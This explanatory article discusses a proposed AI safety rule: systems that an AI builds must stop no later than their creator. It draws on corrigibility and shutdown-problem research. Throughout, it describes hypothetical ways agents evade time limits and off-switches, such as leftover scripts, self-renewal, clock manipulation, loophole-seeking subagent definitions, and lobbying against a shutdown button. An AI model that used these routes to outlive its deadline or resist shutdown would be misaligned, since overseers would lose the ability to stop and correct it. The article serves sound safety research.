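# Requiring AI-built successors to inherit or shorten their creator's time horizon

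## Why a time limit on one AI does not bind what it builds

The inheritance rule is a proposed AI safety requirement that any system an AI builds, starts or trains must stop running no later than the AI that made it. It extends an older and simpler precaution, which is to give an AI a fixed amount of time for its task and then switch it off. That limit applies only to the one AI, so a second system that it started before its time ran out can keep running.

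### An agent with 24 hours

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. Theorists usually write the objective as a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, and model the agent as picking the action with the highest expected number. Engineers who train agents by trial and error instead give the agent rewards as it acts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to a high total. An episode is the stretch of activity over which the rewards add up.

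Suppose a firm tells such an agent to maximize the balance of one bank account over the next 24 hours and then switch itself off. The balance is the agent's objective, and the end of the 24 hours is its deadline, the time by which it must have stopped running. If the firm trained the agent on simulated trading days and scored each day separately, one episode lasted one day. If the agent gives no weight to the following morning's balance when it makes choices, it is a short-horizon, or "myopic", agent. An agent with a deadline isn't necessarily myopic, since it could spend the whole day working to increase next year's balance and still shut down on time. In this example, the firm intends the deadline and the horizon to fall at the same moment.

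The agent may do all the trading itself, or it may write a trading script and rent a server to run it, or start a copy of itself to watch a second market. Any system an agent builds or starts is its successor, and the agent is that successor's creator. A successor here can work alongside its creator as well as replace it. A successor that does part of its creator's own task is a subagent. The script could start more scripts, and every system in the resulting line is a descendant of the first agent.

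### Why designers want time-limited agents

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) argues that an agent that maximises a utility function U has an incentive to stop people from switching it off or rewriting U, because in most cases U ends up higher if the agent is still there to maximise it. The incentive remains even if the agent learns that its programmers meant to give it a different objective, because the correction would still score worse under U.

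*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) illustrates the incentive with a toy simulation of an agent that runs a car factory and can build ten cars in each time step. A petrol car earns 2 points until the public presses a button to end petrol production, and loses 2 points after that. An electric car always earns 1. Without lobbying, people press the button at the end of the sixth step. But the agent can also build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for a later press. Each step of lobbying gives up 2 points, but each step added before the press can earn 20 points instead of 10. The agent was not programmed to resist the button, but in Holtman's runs these scores led it to lobby for delay whenever it had any lobbying power.

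A short horizon removes much of an agent's reason to resist shutdown or gather power. The bank-balance agent loses nothing by being off on the second day, because no balance after the first day counts. A stake in a power station or a friendly legislator might help it greatly over ten years, but hardly by tomorrow. Even before considering successors, though, the time limit only reduces the set of dangerous plans worth pursuing. A shutdown at noon would still deprive the agent of its afternoon's trading, so it keeps some reason to resist being stopped early, and a very capable system could do great damage in a day.

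Tim Tyler's essay *Stopping Superintelligence* predates the other discussions of the problem described here. In it, he judged that building a machine that can switch itself off at a specified time is a fairly tractable engineering problem. He added that people who can stop a misbehaving machine can probably reprogram and restart it, which gives them a crude way to correct its goals.

### What a successor does to the limit

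Suppose the bank-balance agent writes a trading script in its second hour and starts it on a rented server. The script raises the balance, as the firm asked. At the end of the day the agent switches itself off on schedule, but the script keeps trading. This can happen even if the agent never planned for the second day, because a script that loops forever is shorter to write than one that checks the date.

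A successor that is only a simple loop would be a nuisance to the firm, but a capable agent with the objective "maximise the balance" and no end date would have every incentive that the time limit removed. It would lose years of future gains if it were switched off, and long-term investments in resources and influence would be worthwhile again. The firm's logs would still show that the original agent complied exactly with its deadline.

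Advocates of the fixed time window have hoped that secret copies, at least, would be harmless after the deadline, because a copy has the same time-bound objective and so nothing to gain later. This is true of a perfect copy whose end time is a calendar date, but a copy that counts 24 hours from its own start, and is started in hour 23, runs until hour 47. The argument also doesn't apply to the trading script, which was never a copy, because an agent can write software with a different objective from its own.

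Tyler described the choice of horizon as a dilemma. If the agent's preferences extend past its switch-off date, it has a motive to build machines, or hire help, to manage the world after it is gone. If they stop at that date, problems can build up after it, because an agent that gives no value to anything after 2100 will not properly protect the world of 2101 from its own waste products. A successor left running is much like that waste. A short horizon therefore removes one reason to make long-lived successors but gives the agent no reason to shut them down.

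A successor can also be a physical machine. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Abortable plans*, imagines an AI that must paint a car pink and does so by building tiny self-replicating machines. When the operators press the shutdown button, the AI suspends itself as designed, but the machines it has already made may carry on.

### From off-switches to deadlines

The best-known requirement on what an AI builds concerns obedience to people and sets no time limit. Soares and colleagues call an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates or assists outside correction, including being shut down. A corrigible agent also must not manipulate or deceive its programmers, should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself. They note that, because of this last requirement, a corrigible agent may create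 new agents only if those are corrigible too.

They then turned the idea into conditions on a utility function for an agent with a shutdown button. The function must give the agent reason to shut down when somebody presses the button, and no reason to prevent or cause the press. It must give the agent reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should carry on with its normal task. Nayebi (2026) lists the condition on successors as "corrigible progeny". Shorter statements of the problem omit this condition. For example, the philosopher Elliott Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing agents that shut down when the button is pressed, do not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. On that definition, building a successor that ignores the button is a fault only if it counts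 as resisting shutdown.

The separate condition earns its place, because an agent can have perfectly good manners about its own off-switch and still build machines that lack one. Tyler had suggested removing an agent's objection to shutdown by keeping the utility of being off equal, at all times, to the expected utility of being on. Soares and colleagues analysed a formal version of this balancing act, based on a technique of Stuart Armstrong's, one of the paper's co-authors. Write $U_N$ for the normal objective and $U_S$ for an objective that rewards safe shutdown. The agent takes an action $a_1$, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and then acts once more. Its overall objective is

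$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody presses it} \end{cases}$$

where the correction term is

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1].$$

Adding $f(a_1)$ to the expected value of $U_S$ after a press cancels the two $U_S$ terms and leaves the expected value of $U_N$ without a press. The two branches therefore have the same expected value, so the agent will not accept any loss under $U_N$ just to change the chance of a press. If a press occurs, the agent shuts down.

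The cancellation also removes any concern for successors. In the paper's example, the agent begins a construction project and writes the software that will control the heavy machinery. It could make the machinery halt safely on a shutdown command, but this would take slightly longer. With invented numbers, the project is worth 100 under $U_N$ without the halting code and 99 with it, while $U_S$ assigns −1,000 to machinery that cannot be halted and 0 to machinery that can. Because $f$ cancels the −1,000, the agent compares only 100 with 99 and omits the code. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however little the agent gains by omitting the code and however large the shutdown penalty.

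They trace the failure to a conflict between two of their conditions. An agent that behaves exactly like a $U_N$-maximiser until the button is pressed cannot use any resources to keep its successors stoppable, since a $U_N$-maximiser would not. The agent must therefore be allowed to use some, and they leave open how much. With no limit, it might waste valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Holtman later constructed a safety layer and proved that agents equipped with it meet all the conditions, including the one on successors, in a large class of toy universes without hostile forces. He also reports a case in which an agent that provably satisfies every condition is still less corrigible than one would like.

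Armstrong soon generalized the problem. In *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015), he observes that an agent instructed to achieve a goal within a fixed number of computer cycles can create a subagent that pursues the goal without that limit. He also notes that an agent that switches itself off need not switch off its subagents, a category he found almost impossible to define. A time limit is another restriction of this type.

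A lasting illustration comes from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and ends up with a flooded workshop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the corrigibility paper, used the scene in an online novel he was co-writing, where the inhabitants of a fictional world called dath ilan draw up principles for an AI of limited ambition. He meant the principles seriously. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022), he described them as the sort one would build into a bounded system so that it could carry out a single task without destroying the world, and he challenged readers to write a better list.

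A passage in *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* describes a broom with a naive off-switch, one that turns off "just that broom". The broom might animate others that have no off-switch, or build some other automatic process for filling cauldrons. The second possibility matters because it covers successors that look nothing like their creator. Yudkowsky proposes that all of the AI's designs and strategies also contain an off-switch, so that the operators can abort them one by one or all together.

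His list also includes time limits. The AI's task must be bounded in time, and so must every piece of thinking inside it. Loops must run for a set number of rounds rather than until some condition holds, and there can be no search for a strategy that lasts beyond, say, five minutes. Where a job splits into stages, a separate instance of the AI should perhaps handle each stage without looking past that stage's results. The list requires the things the AI builds to have off-switches, but it doesn't require them to have time limits.

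Tyler worried that a machine told to turn itself off might leave behind an army of "minions and hired help" still working on the original task. He proposed that the machine treat any minions it makes as part of its own body and make sure they turn off when it does. It should also track any subcontractors it hires and tell them to stop. Before the switch-off, he wanted a quiet period in which the machine's utility would depend on not doing what it had been doing, giving it a motive to call off its helpers in time. These measures all depend on the creator, because the minions have no stopping time of their own. If the creator crashes or loses track of a server, the minions may keep running.

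None of these works states the inheritance rule in full. Soares and colleagues place a condition on everything an agent creates, and Tyler wanted a machine and its minions to share a stopping time. The inheritance rule combines these ideas and gives each successor its own deadline. If an agent with deadline $D_0$ creates a successor with deadline $D_1$, the rule requires $D_1 \le D_0$. The same applies to anything the successor creates, so $D_2 \le D_1$, and no descendant may run past $D_0$. A stricter version, the shortening rule, requires each successor's limit to be shorter than its creator's.

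The inheritance rule neither implies corrigibility nor follows from it. A trading program that has a working off-switch but sits on a forgotten server satisfies corrigibility's condition on successors, yet it can run for years. A program that ignores every command until midnight and then stops satisfies the inheritance rule but is not corrigible. Most of a deadline's appeal is that, unlike an off-switch, it works even if nobody knows the system exists or wants it stopped, which matters when an agent can start more processes in a day than its operators could count.

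## Which horizon is inherited, and how sharing differs from shortening

A rule that a successor inherits its creator's "horizon" is ambiguous, because writers on AI use the word for at least four quantities. One is the deadline, or stopping time. Another is the horizon of concern, the last moment whose outcomes count in an agent's objective. A third is planning depth, or how far ahead the agent computes the consequences of its actions. The fourth, looser use is for how long the effects of those actions last. The inheritance rule passes on only the deadline, and an agent can respect any one of these limits while breaking another.

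### Four limits that come apart

A program that must stop at midnight tonight can still have the health of a forest in 2100 as its objective. It could spend the day buying land and signing conservation contracts, then stop on time, even though its horizon of concern is more than seventy years away.

A thermostat has the opposite profile. It can run for ten years without any foresight, because it only compares the room's temperature with a setting and switches the boiler on or off. It therefore satisfies the strictest possible limit on planning depth but breaks any deadline shorter than ten years. It fits the definition of a "non-planning" agent in the *Planning Horizon* section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, which is an agent that does not consider the future when it decides. The book reserves "myopic" for a planner that looks only one step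 ahead, so the term there describes planning depth, not which outcomes the objective counts.

Planning depth can be shorter or longer than the horizon of concern. A chess program's objective may depend only on the final result, sixty moves away, while its search covers the next six. A bond-trading agent may give no weight to anything after midnight and still have to forecast thirty years of interest payments, because tonight's buyers will price the bonds based on those payments.

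Effects can outlast all the other limits. The bank-balance agent could raise tonight's balance by taking out a ten-year loan in the firm's name. Its deadline and horizon of concern both fall at midnight, but the firm would make repayments for a decade. Conversely, a program that displays the time on a screen might run for ten years, though each of its effects lasts a minute.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) precisely defines two agents that plan and act over different lengths of time. The "short time horizon" agent plans only N time steps ahead but goes on acting forever. It never develops a capability whose benefits would take more than N steps to arrive, which makes its actions easier for overseers to interpret. The "safety interlock" agent stops after a set number of steps, $T_{max}$, but its planning model contains no such stop, so it plans as if it would run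 forever. Holtman left the stop out so that the agent would have no direct incentive to disable it. However, he expects any sub-agent it builds to lack the interlocks, including the time limit, because adding them would not raise the creator's score in the world it plans for.

Limiting how far ahead an agent plans doesn't reliably limit its effects either. *MONA* (2025), which studies a method for training agents over short horizons, notes that an agent looking M steps ahead can still carry out a longer exploit by accident, if the setup for the exploit also scores well within M steps. *MONA* describes this as very unlikely in practice, since long exploits are hard to find without planning for them. An agent could much more easily leave a successor running by accident, like the trading script on its rented server.

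Some formal work treats how long an agent cares about outcomes and how long it runs as the same quantity. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) gives its agent a "lifetime" of m steps, so that it cares about everything up to step m and nothing after, and adds that the agent is "presumably" then retired. This is harmless in a model with a single agent, but an agent that builds a successor can be retired at step m while the successor keeps running.

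Discounting blurs the horizon of concern in another way. Many theorists have an agent count later rewards for less instead of cutting them off at a date. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the "effective horizon" of such an agent as the number of steps that contains all but a small fraction ε of the total weight. If each step has γ times the weight of the step before, the effective horizon is

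$$H(\varepsilon) = \lceil \log_\gamma \varepsilon \rceil .$$

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the first 459 steps carry 99% of the weight. Later steps carry the other 1%, so a large enough reward after step 459 can still decide what the agent does. Such an agent has an effective horizon but no horizon of concern in the strict sense.

The deadline is the most practical of these quantities to pass on, because an outsider can check whether a process is still running. The horizon of concern is part of the objective, and no line of code sets it in a trained successor. The purpose of a job is often to produce lasting effects. For example, a firm that commissions a bridge design wants the bridge to keep standing.

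But under this choice, the inheritance rule would allow the bank-balance agent to start a subagent at noon that stops at midnight and spends its twelve hours working toward next year's balance. If a successor's objective is explicit, a designer can prevent this by also requiring that its horizon of concern be no later than its creator's.

### The rules as inequalities

Number the agents in a line of descent 0, 1, 2 and so on, starting with the first creator. Agent n starts at time $S_n$ and must have stopped by $D_n$, so its lifetime is $L_n = D_n - S_n$. Measure all times on one clock. The inheritance rule is then

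$$D_{n+1} \le D_n .$$

The shortening rule has two versions, depending on whether the limit is a date or a duration:

$$D_{n+1} < D_n \qquad \text{or} \qquad L_{n+1} < L_n .$$

The induction and the chain lengths that follow come from these definitions, not from a published source.

Suppose the first agent, agent 0, has a deadline $D_0$ of midnight. Then no descendant may run past midnight, however many generations later it is built. The bound holds for agent 0 by definition. If $D_n \le D_0$, the rule gives $D_{n+1} \le D_n \le D_0$, so by induction the bound holds for every generation. If each creator copies its own deadline to its successors, every inequality becomes an equality and the whole family stops at midnight. The argument also works when agents have many successors each, because it applies to every line of descent separately.

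The proof works only if the rule covers every creation. The induction gives no guarantee for a process that the rule doesn't cover, or for that process's descendants. If the rule covers 99 creations out of 100 and the misses are independent, a descendant a hundred generations down has a 37% chance that every link above it was covered. Misses need not be random, and *Tackling the subagent problem* warns that an imperfect definition of "subagent" is an excuse to create one that skirts the definition.

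The two versions of the shortening rule differ greatly in strength. A successor with an earlier deadline than its creator's obviously satisfies the inheritance rule. A successor with a shorter lifetime may not. If an agent with 24 hours to run starts a 23-hour successor at hour 23, the successor's lifetime is shorter, but it runs until hour 46. In fact the lifetime version is weaker than the inheritance rule, because a successor always starts later than its creator did:

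$$L_{n+1} = D_{n+1} - S_{n+1} \le D_n - S_{n+1} < D_n - S_n = L_n .$$

A successor that shares its creator's deadline has a shorter lifetime because it starts later, but one with a shorter lifetime could still outlast its creator's deadline. The shortening rule is therefore stricter than the sharing rule only if it requires an earlier deadline.

### Lifetimes counted from each agent's start

Many time limits are durations, such as "run for 24 hours". Suppose each agent passes on the same duration and starts its successor at hour 23 of its own run. The nth successor then starts at hour 23n and stops at hour 23n + 24, so the tenth stops at hour 254, more than ten days after the first agent began. The chain can continue indefinitely even though every agent has the same limit as its creator and obeys it.

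Shrinking the durations can bring the chain to an end. Suppose each successor starts when its creator stops and gets half its creator's lifetime. The total is

$$24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + \cdots = 48 ,$$

so every agent in the chain has stopped by hour 48. The general result is that if each lifetime is a fixed fraction r of the one before, the chain lasts no longer than $L_0/(1-r)$. Cutting only a tenth each time would stretch it to 240 hours.

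If each successor instead gets one hour less than its creator, the lifetimes run 24, 23, 22 and so on down to 1, for a total of 300 hours. This chain lasts much longer than the halving one but contains at most 23 successors, whereas halving allows any number.

A workable lifetime rule has to specify how much each generation loses, because a chain can continue forever even if each lifetime is shorter than the last. For example, if the creator gets 24 hours and its nth successor gets 12 + 12/(n + 1) hours, the lifetimes are 24, 18, 16, 15, 14.4 and so on. Every lifetime exceeds 12 hours, so the chain never ends.

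A rule that limits durations also has to specify when successors may start. The totals of 48 and 300 hours hold only if each successor starts no later than its creator stops. Without that condition, a creator could schedule a one-hour successor to start next year without breaking any limit on durations. A fixed end date needs no separate condition, because a process that must have stopped by tonight cannot start next year.

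### Unlimited generations before a fixed date

A fixed deadline limits when a family of agents ends but not how many members it has. Suppose the first agent starts at hour 0 with a deadline at hour 24 and creates a successor at hour 12. That successor creates another at hour 18, which creates another at hour 21, and so on, with each agent creating its successor halfway through its own lifetime. All the agents share one deadline, and each successor has half its creator's lifetime, so they satisfy both the inheritance rule and the lifetime version of the shortening rule. The tenth successor starts about 84 seconds before the deadline and the twentieth about 0.08 seconds before it, and in principle the sequence has no last member.

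A minimum lifetime ends the sequence. If no agent may start with less than one minute left, the sequence stops at the tenth successor, because the eleventh would have only 42 seconds. Real software takes time to start, which imposes some minimum anyway, but it may be a small fraction of a second.

A minimum doesn't limit how many successors each agent has. If every agent in that sequence started two, the tenth generation alone would contain 1,024 agents. A designer worried about a burst of activity before midnight therefore needs a cap on the number of agents or on computing power, as well as a deadline.

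### Renewals and extensions

People often don't know in advance how long they want an agent to run. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* observes that how long people are willing to let a system run often depends on how well it performs. A successful agent will therefore probably get extensions, and each extension raises the question of what happens to its successors' deadlines.

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) compares an agent with a fixed lifetime, which counts rewards up to a set step m, with a constant-horizon agent, which at every step counts rewards over the next H steps. In the paper's example, an agent can collect a reward once, and waiting raises it from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. A constant-horizon agent with H = 2 plans to wait one step and then collect 2/3. When that step arrives, its horizon has moved too, so it now prefers to wait for 3/4.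 It waits forever and never collects anything, whereas a fixed-lifetime agent would collect before step m. The example concerns rewards, not stopping times, but a deadline of "24 hours from now" that someone recalculates every hour fails in the same way, because it never arrives.

Describing each renewed objective as time-bounded also doesn't limit the total time. *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead* shows that two time-bounded utility functions in the same environment can be joined end to end to make another time-bounded utility function. A hundred one-day objectives joined this way are still time-bounded, but the bound is a hundred days, so limiting the total requires a stated final date.

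A simple way to handle renewals is to treat a renewed agent as a successor of its earlier self. *Embedded Agency* (2019) supports this by arguing that there is no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals the same over time. Under the inheritance rule, the renewed agent's deadline can then be no later than the old one, so an agent cannot extend itself. Two agents cannot gain time by renewing each other either, since each renewal is another link in the same chain. Only someone outside the family, normally a person, can grant more time. If successors inherited a duration instead of a date, an agent that reset its own 24-hour limit every 23 hours would reach hour 254 after ten resets, just like the chain of copies.

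Suppose the operators give the first agent another day. If each successor has its own copy of the old deadline, they all stop on schedule, and the operators can renew the ones they still want. If each successor looks up its creator's current deadline, that one decision extends every descendant, including any the operators have forgotten. But looking up the deadline is safer when the operators shorten it. If they move the first agent's deadline from midnight to noon, a successor with its own copy of the old deadline runs twelve hours too long. The inequality should therefore hold at all times, not just at creation, which suggests letting reductions pass down automatically but requiring separate approval to extend each successor.

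A series of short sessions can also continue a project indefinitely. In *Mary, Mary, quite contrary, how long do your agents live?*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz describes a coordinator agent whose session lasts 24 hours. It delegates to helpers that each run for thirty seconds, and at midnight it saves what it has learned to a file and terminates. The next session loads the file in the morning. If the coordinator scheduled that session itself, it would break the inheritance rule by creating a successor with a later deadline. If a person starts each session instead, no agent breaks the rule, and the person decides whether the series continues.

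### Whose clock counts

Comparing two deadlines only makes sense if both refer to the same clock. A footnote in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) credits Carl Shulman with suggesting that an AI could find ways to stop and start its internal clock. An agent that did this could stay within a 24-hour limit by its own clock while running for as long as it liked.

The problem can arise without manipulation. Operators suspend programs for repairs and updates, and *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that from a suspended agent's perspective the world has stopped. If a successor counts only the time it spends running, and its host runs it for one hour a day, a 24-hour horizon lasts 24 days. A successor that checks the calendar would find, when restarted, that its deadline had passed. But it must check before it resumes its work, and a saved copy that someone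 restores after the deadline should count as a new creation.

Passing down the time remaining causes a subtler error. If a creator's message "three hours left" takes two seconds to arrive, a successor that starts its countdown on receipt will stop two seconds after its creator. A thousand successive handovers would add about 33 minutes. Passing down a date avoids this accumulation, but a successor whose clock is ten minutes slow will still stop ten minutes late. A designer can reduce that error by having all the agents read the time from a source that none of them controls.

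### Time to confirm that successors stopped

An equal deadline leaves the creator no time to check that its successors have stopped. If both must stop at midnight, the creator is off by the time it could first discover that a successor is still running. Stop signals also take time to act. Holtman's car-factory simulation, described earlier, includes a sub-agent that runs a second assembly line and acts on a stop signal only in the next time step. A signal sent in the creator's last step would take effect after the creator had stopped.

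This is the main practical reason to shorten dates instead of merely sharing them. A creator that needs a margin m to send a stop signal, wait for the result and try again if necessary should require

$$D_{n+1} \le D_n - m .$$

With a five-minute margin, a successor of the bank-balance agent would stop by 23:55, a successor of that successor by 23:50, and so on. Each generation loses some working time, and the first agent has to run any task that must continue until 23:58. The agent program Hermes, from Nous Research, assigns long-running work in a similar way. Closing a child agent terminates its remaining processes, so a server that must outlast the child has to start in the parent's session.

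The margin also limits the number of generations. No line of descent could reach a 288th generation, because 24 hours contain only 288 five-minute intervals and that generation's deadline would fall at the moment the first agent started.

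## What counts as something the AI created

The inheritance rule binds only what an agent has created, so its guarantee depends on what "created" covers. A program that starts another program is an easy case. But the bank-balance agent, whose deadline is midnight, could arrange for work on its task to continue after midnight in several less obvious ways:

- It copies its own code and settings to a second server and starts the copy.
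- It adds a scheduled job to a server, so that the operating system runs a small trading program every morning.
- It registers a company, which takes over the trading.
- It hires a freelancer through a website to place orders for the next month.
- It asks a market-watching agent, which another firm has run for two years, to trade on its behalf.
- It publishes an article that persuades readers to buy the shares the account holds.

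Armstrong listed similar cases in *The subagent problem is really hard*. He asked whether a corporation, an employee or a "seduced human" is a subagent. He also asked whether a thousand pieces of code are a subagent if they sit on different computers and occasionally communicate. A pile of rocks with water running through it could be conceptual art or a slow computer. An idea that spreads through the population might turn everybody into the AI's subagents.

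### Records of creation

The simplest definition counts whatever the agents' software has recorded as a creation. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for building agents on small language models, keeps such records. When an agent delegates a subtask, the framework gives the sub-agent an identifier, stores the parent's identifier beside it, and sets the sub-agent's depth to one more than the parent's. Anyone with the records can therefore trace a sub-agent back to the first agent. The framework also gives each sub-agent a share of its parent's time allowance.

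These records cover only what agents create through the framework. They list no parent for a copy that the bank-balance agent uploads to an outside server by ordinary file transfer, or for a company or a freelancer.

Even inside a framework, parentage can be unclear. In *OpenSage* (2026), agents create sub-agents with an ordinary tool while they work, and the system keeps them in a shared pool. A parent can search the pool by name or description and reuse an existing sub-agent before making a new one. A sub-agent that one agent made at noon could therefore do a job for another at six. If the two have different deadlines, the cautious choice is to apply the earlier one to that job:

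$$D_{\text{job}} \le \min(D_{\text{maker}}, D_{\text{caller}}) .$$

An AI that copies itself could claim that the copy is the same agent and that it has therefore created nothing. Arbel and Goldstein (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, observe that even a "single" AI agent today is often an ensemble of instances running on several models. They distinguish "thin" identification, which ties each AI action to a responsible person, from "thick" identification, which sorts AIs into separate, lasting units with stable goals. The copy and the original share a responsible person and a goal, so neither kind clearly makes the copy a new agent. The rule can apply a deadline without settling this question if it counts every running process separately, including one that runs a fine-tuned or compressed version of the original model.

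### Defining a successor by its behaviour

Armstrong's best candidate definition of a subagent in 2015 was a reactive intelligence that can plan. In principle, such intelligences would be detectable by their effects. For example, a meteor heading for Earth should have an enormous influence on the future, but such an intelligence would divert it, so the meteor's actual influence would be small.

He then explained that a creator could defeat this definition by programming its subagents not to react in whatever way the definition specified. A trading program that ignores meteors would pass the test and could still trade for decades. Armstrong also imagined an asteroid carrying an alien agent, which will reshape the solar system only if it detects no subagent on Earth. In that case, the test could give exactly the wrong answer.

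An imperfect definition invites the creator to skirt it, as Armstrong warned, so a gap matters much more than it would if the creator chose its methods at random. Suppose the bank-balance agent has 100 ways to set up a trading program, and the rule covers 99 of them, each of which takes a few minutes to register. An agent that chose at random would escape the rule once in a hundred times. An agent that maximises today's balance would choose the uncovered way every time to save those minutes, even if it had no interest in tomorrow.

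In 2016 Armstrong tried a graded measure, based on how much information a possible subagent processes. In his example, an AI called Clippy wants a paperclip that lies behind one of a hundred doors. Opening any door permanently seals all the others. Clippy is about to go to sleep, and a few seconds later somebody will announce the paperclip's location. Before it sleeps, Clippy can program a simple robot that has a sound recorder to open a door.

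A robot that goes to a random door succeeds 1% of the time, while one that listens to the announcement and goes to the correct door succeeds 100% of the time. The difference comes entirely from information that the robot receives and uses after its creator has stopped. Picking one door out of a hundred equally likely ones takes $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits of information.

Armstrong then added a human guard. A robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without looking, while one with a giant cannon has to aim at the guard. A robot with neither must negotiate with, seduce or trick the guard, which takes far more processing. He could extend the scale with more guards, or with other agents that have goals of their own. He put a robot that Clippy moves into and fully controls at the top of the scale, and a robot that carries out a prepared action, such as opening a random door, at the bottom.

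Armstrong thought this would probably fail without some further idea. The guard example suggests one reason, since the robot with the neutron bomb processes the least information and does the most harm, so a cap on information processing would favour the bomb. A creator could also get around the cap by splitting up the processing. Suppose Clippy programs a hundred robots, each to open one particular door if the announcement names it. Together they always get the paperclip, but each robot only has to answer one yes-or-no question, and because the answer is almost always no, it carries only about 0.08 bits.

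Information processing is also the wrong thing to measure for a rule about deadlines. A scheduled job that buys the same share every morning without checking the price processes almost no information and can run for years. An inheritance rule that covers every process, however simple, doesn't need to define an agent, but it still has to specify when a creator has brought a process about.

### Ownership and control

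Holtman's mathematical model doesn't separate what an agent created from everything else, because it treats everything in the universe as a physical process, including sub-agents, people and the weather. He doesn't assume that an agent will see any logical difference between a machine it directs with digital commands and a person it directs with messages over the internet, so the designer has to define the distinction. Holtman considers penalising an agent for any unstoppable sub-agent it created, but notes that this would require definitions of "sub-agent originally created by the agent" and "stopped" with as few loopholes as possible.

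Holtman's example of a hobby club is hard to classify under either definition. The agent that runs his car factory starts a club and subsidises it. Members meet to have fun and build petrol engines, which the agent uses in its cars. Then the public presses the button to end petrol-car production. The agent will probably stop the subsidy, but Holtman asks whether it has the right to disband the club. If it does, and the members want to start another club with their own money, does the agent have to stop them?

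A midnight deadline would raise the same questions. The agent founded the club, but the members' enthusiasm may keep it going. Holtman suggests that property rights could be a starting point for separating the agent's activity from the members'. "Stop" could then mean minimizing motion and some kinds of energy conversion in the parts of the world the agent owns. Under that definition, the agent's workshop would shut down, but a new club in a member's garage could continue.

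An agent can easily avoid ownership, though. The trading script in the earlier example ran on a rented server, and an agent that sold its own server to a stranger at 23:59 would own nothing still running at midnight. Companies cause a similar difficulty. Kuipers (2012), in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, argues that corporations already participate in society as artificial intelligent agents, and describes a corporation as an entity that the state creates through a legal agreement. If that description is taken literally, the bank-balance agent creates nothing when it registers a company. Arbel and Goldstein propose a type of company for AI agents, the "A-corp", which always has human owners, so a rule limited to what the agent itself owns would miss every A-corp.

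Control is a better test than ownership, and lawyers already use it. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) quotes the standard legal definition of an agent as someone who agrees to act on another person's behalf and under that person's control. A freelancer who takes orders from the bank-balance agent is in a similar position, although lawyers would look for a human or company behind the orders. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that when AI agents can hire people for tasks, it is less clear who is responsible for the results. If the inheritance rule ignored people, an agent could replace any forbidden script with a freelancer. But the rule can't sensibly require a person to stop running, so at most it can require the job to end by midnight.

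### Everything the agent's actions bring about

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, define creation much more broadly. If an AI system A takes actions that "create" another AI system B, they call B a descendant of A, and B's own descendants are descendants of A too. They want "creation" to include at least three cases:

- A creates B *intentionally* if A's own planning selects actions because they are useful for creating B.
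- A creates B *subserviently* if a person or another AI system uses A as a tool to create B.
- A creates B *accidentally* if neither A nor any system directing it intended to.

If the bank-balance agent starts a copy of itself to watch a second market, it creates that copy intentionally. If an engineer asks a coding assistant to write a trading agent, the assistant creates it subserviently. Critch and Krueger also give an example they call unlikely but enlightening, in which an AI system searches the space of computer programs without constraint and happens to write a dangerous AI. A rule limited to intentional creation would not cover that program. It would also require reading the creator's plans, which is much harder than checking what is running.

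They introduced the concept of descendants to discuss how purposes are inherited. A system has a "heritable purpose" if its own actions directly benefit that purpose and the collective actions of its descendants do too. They compare this with a corporation that only ever creates subsidiaries that serve its original purpose. If a subsidiary later defects, or creates another that does, the purpose isn't perfectly heritable.

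A deadline has to pass down more strictly than this. A hundred descendants could together advance a purpose even if one of them worked against it, but a single descendant that runs past the deadline breaks the inheritance rule.

Critch and Krueger acknowledge that the field lacks a rigorous, usable definition of creating a descendant. Some definitions would be too restrictive to apply to reality, and others too permissive to yield safety results even in theory. "Know it when we see it" might fail for systems that replicate, or engineer new systems, in ways that people wouldn't easily recognise. Critch and Krueger attribute part of the difficulty to theoretical models in which an AI affects its environment only through well-defined actuators, since a real system is itself part of the physical world. As a next experimental step, they suggest building environments designed to make descendants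 easy to identify, where researchers could try to predict which behaviours are likely to produce them.

The four definitions give different answers for the bank-balance agent's options:

| Option | Recorded as a creation | Reacts and plans | Under the agent's control | Caused by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Only if started through the framework | Yes | Until the agent gives up access | Yes |
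| Scheduled job | Usually not | Not if it is simple | Until the agent gives up access | Yes |
| Company | No | Yes, through its staff | While the agent directs it | Yes |
| Hired person | No | Yes | While the job lasts | The work, but not the person |
| Existing agent | No | Yes | For the task | The new task, but not the agent |
| Persuasive text | No | No, but its readers do | Not after publication | Yes, with some of what readers do |

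### Starting an agent and giving it work

The table's last column separates existing agents and hired people from the work they do for the creator. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It proposes a public register that ties each AI agent to a legally responsible person or organisation, and it calls any AI agent that another AI agent created a "replicant". Replicants include sub-agents that an agent creates to do part of its task under its direction, which often end with the task. They also include copies that an agent makes of itself, which persist and act in workflows of their own. An existing AI agent that is given part of another agent's task becomes that agent's sub-agent, but not a replicant.

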